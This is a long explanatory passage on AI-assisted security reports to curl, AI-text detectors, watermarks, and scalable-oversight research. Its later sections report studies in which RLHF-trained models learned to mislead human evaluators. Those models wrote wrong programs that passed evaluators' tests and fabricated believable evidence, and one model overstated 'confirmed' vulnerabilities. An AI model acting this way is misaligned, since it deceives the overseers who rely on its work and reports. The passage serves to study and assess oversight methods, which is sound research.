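By then AI tools were also finding real flaws. In mid-December, all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication had been found by such tools, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. By January, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. A ban on AI-assisted reports would have excluded them.

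In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would stop paying for security reports on 31 January, after paying about $101,000 in total. According to a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Stenberg had acknowledged in 2025 that ending them might drive away some skilled researchers and might not deter people who thought they were helping.

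### Good reports replace the false ones

When the rewards ended, curl also moved its security reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Submissions fell, though some slop still arrived. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) could not tell whether ending the rewards or moving to GitHub was responsible. The team returned to HackerOne on 1 March, partly because GitHub did not let it publish invalid reports, but did not bring back the rewards.

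Reports then arrived faster than ever. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* that by mid-April the team was receiving one every 20 hours on average, more than twice the rate of 2025. But the new reports were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) said that slop was no longer a problem and that the team was confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities. He compared this with the 2024 level, which the dashboard lists as 13%. The share of confirmed reports was more than double that of 2025. Almost every report now showed signs of AI use, such as great length and detail.

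Most of these reports in 2026 pointed to a real problem, but about five in six wrongly claimed to have found a vulnerability. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% described ordinary bugs. Together with the confirmed vulnerabilities, this brings the share that pointed to a real problem to nearly three-fifths, compared with just over a third during the scheme's first five and a half years. The other reports were not necessarily invented, since some described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered. Stenberg wrote in late 2026 that made-up reports had practically disappeared since spring.

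By November, Stenberg had counted 81 vulnerabilities that the team had confirmed in 2026. Some came from scans that the project had agreed to, so the total is not directly comparable with the 12 that came through HackerOne in 2025.

### More work from better reports

In June, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the project would accept no vulnerability reports during July. In May he had written that he was spending almost all his days on reports, and that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his working hours.

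Better reports had not reduced the team's work. The team can close a false report once it has refuted it, but for a true one it must also judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, find out which version introduced the flaw and write a public advisory. Suppose, as an invented example, that checking a report took four hours in 2025 and takes one hour now, and that each confirmed vulnerability needs another ten hours. The 181 reports and 12 vulnerabilities of 2025 would have taken 844 hours. At the rate of April 2026, a year would bring about 440 reports and 68 vulnerabilities, which would take 1,120 hours, about a third more than in 2025 even though checking is four times as fast.

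The July pause went well for the maintainers, who reviewed pending changes and took time off. No emergency came up, but when reports resumed in August, Stenberg could not yet say whether attackers had benefited. A pause also leaves any undiscovered flaws in place for someone to report later.

In October the team began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity. Outsiders can now help assess and fix these flaws, but Stenberg acknowledged that this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. The team has also raised its standard for the lowest grade of vulnerability, and increasingly rejects reports that depend on strange combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. It cannot dismiss every minor vulnerability, because another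 organisation could register the flaw officially anyway.

Some opponents of AI urged Stenberg to ignore machine-assisted reports, but he replied that this would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities. When Stack Overflow or Wikipedia removes a correct machine-written text, it loses only that text, but if curl ignored a correct report, the flaw would remain in billions of devices. A release in October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough that the team released early. curl's policy therefore allows reporters to find flaws with AI but asks them to explain the flaws briefly in their own words.

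### What a demonstration can settle

In a guide from mid-2026, Stenberg asked reporters to include a reproducer, which is a script or small program that the team can run to trigger the flaw. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a vulnerability, but he says it now takes "a prompt or two". A model can also write a polished explanation with little effort, but the maintainers can run a reproducer and see what curl does.

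Suppose someone reports that a hostile server can crash curl, and supplies a script that starts a test server on the maintainer's computer and connects curl to it. If curl crashes, the maintainer knows within a minute that the crash is real, without reading hundreds of lines of explanation. If curl doesn't crash, the claim might still be true, because the crash could depend on another version of curl. But the maintainer can ask for a script that works instead of searching the code for a flaw that may not exist.

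Under curl's policy, even a real crash usually does not count as a vulnerability if it has no worse effect, since a hostile server can already cause considerable trouble by other means. The code submitted to reproduce a problem may also use curl in a way that the documentation warns against. Deciding such cases takes someone who knows the program and how people use it.

The largest batch of findings with reproducers came in November 2026 from OSS Scanner, a service run by Anthropic that searches open-source projects for flaws. It reported 45 vulnerabilities. The team agreed with five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about. In total, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described a real problem, but the team considered only 11% to be vulnerabilities. The team's stricter standard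 probably explains part of that low figure.

A smaller scan in May had a similar result. Anthropic's model Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After several hours of examination, the security team concluded that only one was a vulnerability, and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three described documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug.

### Whether ending rewards or asking for demonstrations did more

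False reports probably fell more because the rewards ended than because the project moved to GitHub. Submissions dropped soon after the money stopped, and the slop did not come back when the project returned to HackerOne. Good reports continued without payment. By mid-March no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*.

But the tools were improving at the same time. Someone who would have sent an invented flaw in 2025 could have found a real one a few months later with a better model. In an informal poll in April, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were also receiving more and better reports. curl's decision about rewards cannot explain the improvement at other projects, so better tools probably account for most of the rise in quality. They may also have removed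 much of the slop, but they improved too close to the time of curl's decision to say how much.

There is less reason to credit working demonstrations of bugs with ending the false reports. Stenberg published his guide after those reports had largely stopped, and the current policy still does not require a demonstration. Demonstrations seem to have helped more with the reports that followed, by letting maintainers confirm real problems quickly. They may also have added to the workload, since a reporter can now ask a model to demonstrate a minor bug that no user has ever encountered.

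## Newer detectors, practised readers and watermarks

When curl's maintainers could confirm a flaw by running a script, it mattered little who had written the report. Most communities have no such test, so they still try to work out which posts a machine wrote. The detectors that Stack Exchange tried in 2023 wrongly flagged about a third of human posts. The best current detectors make far fewer mistakes, at least on longer passages of ordinary English prose.

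### Training a detector on its own mistakes

Many early detectors measured perplexity, so they tended to flag any text with predictable wording. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, give the example of the Declaration of Independence, which looks machine-written by this measure because models have seen it in training. Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education uses, is instead a neural network trained on examples of human and machine-written text to tell the two apart.

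They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, including reviews, books, news and Wikipedia articles. For each document they used in training, a language model wrote a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same topic with about the same length. For an 80-word, three-star review of a café, for instance, they would ask the model for a three-star review of that café in about 80 words. If the human examples had all been reviews and the machine-written ones all essays, the network could have scored well just by telling reviews from essays.

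After about 40,000 examples of each kind of text, adding more at random hardly helped, because most were too easy. The developers ran the detector on the remaining human documents and collected those it wrongly flagged. They had models write a mirror for each, added both to the training set and trained the detector again. They repeated this until the detector stopped improving. The false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on human documents they had set aside, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles.

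The 28 million documents included 165,000 texts by people writing in English as a second language. Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays that detectors had misclassified in 2023. It wrongly flagged 0.09% of another 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities, which is far below the 2023 detectors' 61% but still several times Pangram's overall rate of 0.02%.

### Checking the claim of 1 in 10,000

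Those are the company's own results. Max Spero, its chief executive, now estimates that Pangram wrongly flags roughly one human text in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a lower rate for academic essays, one in 25,000.

Only a large test can check a rate this low. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) ran Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent models, and neither detector made a mistake. But a detector that wrongly flagged one human text in 100 would still have a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 200 human texts.

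The best independent check is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period and counted any flag as a mistake. The detector flagged two, or about 1 in 10,000, which matches Spero's estimate almost exactly. But with so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 2,800.

Other tests had similar results. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one on texts of many kinds and lengths. All three commercial detectors had false positive rates below 1%, and Pangram made almost no errors of either kind, according to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) found that Pangram 4.1 had a false positive rate of 0.00% and caught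 96.7% of fully machine-written documents.

If Stack Overflow had used a detector in June 2023 that caught 96.7% of machine-written answers and wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 human ones, about 97% of the flags would have been right, compared with 12% for a detector that only just met the company's requirement. But nobody appears to have shown that Pangram does this well on programming answers. The question-and-answer texts in its 2024 benchmark came from places such as r/AskHistorians and r/explainlikeimfive, where people write in paragraphs.

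### Texts that detectors judge badly

Pangram advises against scanning short lists, outlines, mathematics, single sentences and formulaic text such as instruction manuals. Its version 3.1 needed at least 75 words, according to Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.1*. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that version 4.1 also isn't meant for reference sections or AI translations. These limits exclude a lot of what people post online. A Stack Overflow answer, for example, may be two sentences and ten lines of code.

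Pangram also misses more text in other languages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught only 71% of the machine-written texts in a non-English benchmark.

Text from an unfamiliar model can also be harder to detect, though more so for some detectors than for others. In its developers' tests, Pangram caught more than 99% of the text from each of seven open models that had not been used in its training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), GPTZero caught every article by GPT-4o but only 77% of those by o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study. In a deliberately difficult test by the research group Epoch AI, Pangram and GPTZero each missed about a tenth of the machine-written passages.

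Text edited by a model raises a different problem, because people disagree about whether detectors should flag it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on the abstracts of scientific papers from 2013 to 2015, before and after a model lightly edited them. Pangram flagged none of the originals. It flagged 64% of the edited versions, and GPTZero flagged 38%. Many of those flags would be correct under Stack Overflow's rules, but Wikipedia allows basic corrections by a model.

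Some detectors now have a "mixed" label for text that is partly machine-written, but it is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined university application essays from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled them as AI, but both detectors' false positive rates rose when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use, sharply in Pangram's case. A community that punished people over "mixed" labels should therefore expect a false positive rate far above 1 in 10,000.

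Good detectors can also contradict each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an older version of Pangram on 1,000 newspaper articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles. In 108 of those cases, Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. One detector must have been wrong each time, but the comparison cannot show which.

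Most tests of detectors use whole texts that a model wrote from a short request, but experienced Wikipedia editors tend to use models differently. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on three more realistic tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Models wrote the first paragraph of a new section, summarised an article for its introduction, or removed bias from a sentence such as "The weather in London is horrible." For the paragraphs, the researchers gave the models relevant web material and questions about the content, so the results resembled the human originals more closely than in earlier tests.

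Researchers ran eight detectors on 101,940 human and machine-written texts. Detectors trained on labelled examples were right 78% of the time on average. Zero-shot detectors, which rely on general statistical measures instead, averaged 58%. Guessing would score 50% on an even mix of human and machine-written texts. These averages are a poor guide to how well the best commercial detector performs, but they show how much easier it is to spot an article that a chatbot wrote from scratch than a paragraph it helped with.

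### Readers who use ChatGPT for their own writing

Russell and colleagues mainly tested how well people could recognise machine-written text. They collected 150 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including *National Geographic* and *The New York Times*, and had a model write another article for each with the same title and subtitle. Readers judged the 300 articles in five batches of 60 and explained every decision in a paragraph. In two of the batches, the researchers tried to disguise the machine-written articles.

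The researchers first hired five people through a freelancing website. Four of them never used chatbots for writing, and they did little better than guessing. They caught 57% of the machine-written articles in the first batch but wrongly flagged just over half of the human ones. Even so, they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The fifth person, who edited machine-written text every day, made almost no mistakes, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar experience. The table shows how the five experienced readers did on all 300 articles, without training or feedback.

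| | Machine-written articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Reader 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| Reader 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| Reader 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| Reader 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% |
| Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% |

The majority was wrong about one article out of 300. On average, each reader wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human-written articles. If those mistakes were unrelated, three or more readers would wrongly flag the same article only about once in 600. In the volunteers' test, Stack Exchange moderators also rarely made the same false accusation.

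The readers looked for different things, so their mistakes were partly independent. About 53% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, 36% sentence structure, 25% grammar and punctuation, and 24% originality. One reader concentrated on whether quotations sounded like real speech. Another was the only one to notice the names the models often used. About two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included an Emily or a Sarah. The readers also noticed that journalists keep writing "says", while models vary it with words like "notes" and "explains".

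People without this experience often looked for the wrong signs. They took any unusual word or neutral tone as evidence of a machine, and thought people were more likely than models to write grammatically. Practised readers could also be misled, as when a journalist used "crucial". Reader 3 treated slang and contractions as signs of a human author, which worked until o1-pro began using them. Reader 3 then caught only five of the 30 machine-written articles in the fourth batch and none in the fifth.

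These results come from professionally edited American journalism, half of it machine-written, so moderators should not expect to do as well with short forum posts. Each judgement also cost $2, or $10 for a panel of five, and Russell and colleagues concluded that human readers could not keep up with forum moderation. A community could still ask several practised members for a second opinion before suspending someone.

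Pangram wrongly flagged three of the 150 human articles in this study, a rate far above 1 in 10,000. The study used an older version of Pangram, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the journalists may have used AI to edit their work.

Russell and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a guide based on the readers' explanations and asked it to judge the articles. At best it caught 78% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 11% of the human ones. General-purpose models have since become much better at this. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* found that the leading models of late 2026 made few false accusations, and that a model's accuracy correlated closely with its general ability (0.94). That makes it more plausible that the GPT-5.5 program on the Discourse forum works as well as its operator says.

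### How a text watermark works

Detectors and practised readers look for a model's unintended habits, while a watermark is a hidden pattern that the model's developer adds deliberately. A model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, after giving each possible next word a probability. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey", but is unlikely to continue with "sugary". Normally a random number determines which of the likely words the model writes.

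A watermark ties some of this randomness to a secret key. OpenAI describes how its version, textGrain, does this. Suppose, to simplify, that the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of 50% each. The system makes two adjusted sets of probabilities, one with "grey" at 70% and "overcast" at 30%, and the other with the figures reversed, so that each word still averages 50%. The key determines which set applies at this point in the text, and the model then picks a word at random using those probabilities. Readers notice nothing because the system favours "grey" in some places and "overcast" in others.

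Someone with the key can work out which word the system would have favoured at each choice and count how often it appears. In this example, that would be about 70% of the time in watermarked text and 50% in any other text. If a passage contains 20 choices, a watermarked one should have about 14 favoured words, but about one ordinary passage in 17 would have that many by chance. With 100 choices, a watermarked passage should have about 70, and only about one ordinary passage in 25,000 would match it. A short text therefore contains too few choices for the detector to tell the two apart reliably.

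The pattern is also weak where the model has little choice. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark cannot affect the next word. The same applies to much of mathematics and code.

Finding the pattern is good evidence that a particular company's model processed the text, but it does not show how much the model wrote. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish an article by Claude from one that Claude heavily edited. It also marks translations, because Claude chooses every word in them. If the German historian imagined by the r/AskHistorians moderator used Claude to translate an answer, the translation would carry the watermark even though all the history was the historian's own. Stan (2026) objected in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the system also marks text Claude has only proofread, which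 the European rule exempts. Anthropic replies that the watermark may be undetectable if Claude makes only a few corrections.

If the detector finds no watermark, a person may have written the text, but so may another company's model, or an older model without a watermark. The text may also be too short for the detector to work, or someone may have edited it.

### OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text in Europe

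OpenAI had considered watermarking ChatGPT's text years earlier. Willison (2024) describes a survey of its users in which 69% expected cheating-detection technology to cause false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a competitor did not. Willison concluded that a watermark would put a company at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats, who could switch to another model.

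The European Union's AI Act reduces that disadvantage by giving every provider the same duty. Article 50 requires them to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect (Apache Software Foundation, *EU AI Act and copyright*). The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, with an exception for very short text, according to Information Age. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a voluntary code of practice that commits them to providing detection systems.

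Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text worldwide. OpenAI announced on 5 October that ChatGPT would add a watermark only in the EU, although businesses anywhere that build on OpenAI's models could switch it on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* called text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations".

OpenAI's tests support its caution. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector, set to a 1% false positive rate, found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics. In another test, run before OpenAI strengthened the watermark in the weaker languages, detection rates ranged from 69% for Spanish to 42% for Romanian. A stricter setting would cause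 fewer false accusations but miss more watermarked text.

OpenAI currently gives access to the detector only to universities and similar institutions that study the technology, so Stack Overflow's moderators cannot use it. Even if they could, the watermark would be of little use to them. The code of practice does not require a watermark in code snippets or in text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 words, and many programming answers are mostly code or short text. Anthropic promised in August to offer a detection service soon.

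In December, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal led to the method Anthropic uses, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools. One reason for OpenAI to keep its detector private is that people who did not understand its errors could use it to accuse someone wrongly, or to clear someone because it found nothing.

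### Substack gives every reader a detector

In 2026 the newsletter platform Substack built the detector Pangram into its site, so that any user could scan a post and see the estimated percentage that was machine-written. Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, said people should know what they were getting. Many readers welcomed the change, but some writers called it a witch hunt. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, said a single false accusation could damage a writer's reputation almost beyond repair.

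Even at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, people who publish regularly can reasonably fear being wrongly flagged. A writer who posts every week for ten years publishes about 520 posts. If readers scan all of them, the chance of at least one false flag is about 5%. If Pangram's mistakes depend on a person's style instead of falling at random, fewer writers would be affected, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

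A Stack Overflow moderator is supposed to look for other evidence before removing an answer, and the author can appeal, whereas a Substack reader can scan a post and share the score without asking the author anything. Emi and Spero had advised against relying on their detector alone to judge academic misconduct, because every detector makes some mistakes.

Substack lets writers switch off scans of their posts, before or after publishing, and report and remove results they believe are wrong. It says the scans do not affect how easily readers can find a post. But readers may take a disabled scan as an admission that the post was machine-written, and people who publish only machine-written posts can disable scans too.

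Some critics had used AI and objected even though the detector had flagged them correctly. Mack Collier, who had written for 20 years without AI, told readers that it made the posts better structured and that there was nothing to apologise for. The detector's score is an estimate and doesn't measure how much work the person did. Substack also added a "How I make this" note, in which writers can describe their use of AI. Sam Illingworth, a professor who strongly criticised the detector, liked the note because it encourages writers and readers to talk to each other. It depends on writers being honest, but it lets them explain how they worked, which a percentage doesn't show.

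### Whether the text is right

None of these methods checks whether a text is correct. Emi and Spero warn that a detector cannot establish whether a text is factual, and advise readers to check the text's sources separately. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its watermark. Russell and colleagues did not examine whether the articles in their study were accurate, and their readers rarely used accuracy as a clue to whether a machine had written them.

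As models improve, knowing that a machine wrote an answer becomes less useful for finding mistakes. In the 2023 Purdue study, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained an error, so a perfect detector would have removed slightly more faulty answers than sound ones. If a newer model gets 90% of its answers right, the same detector would remove nine sound answers for every faulty one.

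## Laboratory experiments on checking answers one could not produce

Companies that train language models face a problem much like the moderators', because they need people to judge answers those people could not have written. After a model learns from a large body of text, developers commonly improve it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

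If raters miss an error, this process rewards it. Suppose that a share a of a model's answers is correct, and that raters approve all of those along with a share m of the wrong ones. Then

share approved = a + (1 − a) × m

In an invented example, raters approve every correct answer and every error they miss. One model writes plainly and gets 50% of its answers right. Raters miss 20% of its errors, so they approve 60% of its answers. Another model writes more smoothly but gets only 40% right. Raters miss 60% of its errors, so they approve 76% of its answers. Training on these ratings would favour the smoother model, although it is wrong more often.

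*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a reward model on Stack Exchange upvotes. A language model trained on the reward model's scores wrote longer but worse answers.

### Sandwiching

To test a way of supervising a model, researchers need a task that the supervisors can't do well but that someone else can grade. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this in 2021, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who grade the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that has read good research, outdated research and nonsense, and doctors would then judge the advice.

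Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts for grading. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. Participants could ask the model anything they liked.

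| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone. Participants learned to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, and to restart the conversation and rephrase the question. With the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up. But they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident. The combined vote on an exam question was wrong 19% of the time even when it was almost certain.

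The participants also learned the right answer after each question, an advantage moderators rarely have. The groups were very small, with five people each at the start. The researchers then excluded one person from each group who had scored 84% or 89% without help, because the design requires people who lack the necessary knowledge or skill.

A forum such as r/AskHistorians would want the experts from a sandwiching experiment as moderators. The forum's specialists judge answers themselves, and nobody grades their judgments, whereas the experts in the experiment only measure how well other people judged. A community could borrow the design by asking its specialists to grade a random sample of answers that ordinary members had accepted, to estimate how many errors those members miss.

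People may have less to add now that models are better. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini on questions that included general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority answer among the people who answered each question was right on 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions.

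The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two best answers, with explanations. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17 percentage points where the model's answer was right, but by only 5 where it was wrong, an improvement that could be due to chance. Unlike the participants in Bowman and colleagues' study, these people couldn't question the model, so the two results don't directly conflict. But the later result suggests that people still gain more from good suggestions than from catching bad ones.

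The design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to non-experts who direct a model to build software they can't fully check.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder to catch. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write tests and run the code.

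Evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of arguments about such stories and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests.

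| Task | Rise in share of all answers approved | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. But the programs were harder to read, and many wrong ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. In the reading task, the trained model made up more believable evidence, such as economic statistics.

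Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly 360 words, before giving it to the model. By their estimate, this made about 87% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model received none of the story. Training could therefore teach the model which arguments sounded good, but not which answers were right.

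Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading setups. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining wrong answers were.

Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. The team said that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts in this way, and that it had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to read long documents. But a hurried rater can still look up a passage, as the evaluators in this experiment could, so a reward model that never sees the story has less information than the people it is supposed to imitate. The reading result is therefore a poor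 guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, although it suggests what can happen when ratings contain almost no information about correctness.

The programming result is more robust. Chandna and colleagues found that the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. The size of the effect probably depends on how little the raters test. A curl maintainer who runs a reporter's script has a similar weakness, because the script shows only what happens in the case its author chose.

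### Critiques written by a model

One way to help raters is to have a model look for errors first. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to comment on code that ChatGPT had written. Paid programmers hid subtle bugs in the code and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught more of the bugs than other programmers who reviewed the same code without help, even though they typically had five years' experience with Python and took about fifty minutes per answer.

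People preferred the model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. But the model reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of such answers as severely. The comparison exaggerates how much critiques help people see errors, because CriticGPT also chose which answers to review again. However, identifying answers that need another review is itself useful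 to a developer.

Wikipedia's automated citation checkers do a similar job and also waste people's time with false alarms. Their task is easier because they only have to compare a claim with one page. They don't flag a false claim if it appears in the source, whereas a critic can object to anything. That makes a critic more useful, but its objections are harder to check.

A critique also helps only if the critic is good enough and the person or model reading it checks what it says. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In three of the five pairs of models, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, it made no clear difference. The critics in those pairs were no better than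 the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges summarised the critiques as testimony and did much less checking of their own. An editor who removed a citation because a tool had flagged it, without opening the source, would make the same mistake.

Showing people more of a model's work may not be enough for them to check it reliably. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an AI agent by reading a record of its steps. Participants missed small errors with large effects, and a display that focused on the steps could also lead them to rely too much on the agent.

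### Debates between models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more elaborate form of help, in which two equally capable models argue for different answers and a person or weaker model decides which answer is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Software marked each quotation that actually appeared in the story. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. Their accuracy was 78% when a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time. Language models acting as judges were right 76% of the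 time after a debate, 48% with only the question and the answers, and 54% when a single model argued for one answer.

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for instance by having them write up to sixteen versions of an argument and using the one another model rated best. More persuasive debaters made a model judge more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser made it less accurate. The University of Zurich's secret comments on r/changemyview resembled the single adviser's arguments, because the Zurich researchers also picked the best of sixteen replies and nobody had the job of arguing against it.

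The marked quotations were essential because, as Khan and colleagues note, a debater defending the wrong answer could otherwise make up a different story. For a similar reason, Wiki Education asks participants for the paragraph that supports each claim.

The hidden story also accounts for much of debate's advantage, because debate seems to have helped mainly by giving judges information they lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, with language models as judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate worked little or no better than having the judge answer alone. When the debaters had an article that was hidden from the judge, letting the judge read it worked better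 than a debate.

Two later studies looked at judges who start out with opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged disputed factual claims after a debate were right 70.1% of the time, while language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, without hiding a text from them. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser left it at about 50%.

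This is some evidence that debate can help people even when no information is hidden, but guessing could account for part of the improvement. With only two answers to choose from, people who began at 41.3% accuracy would be expected to reach 50% by guessing at random. After the debate, participants were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance.

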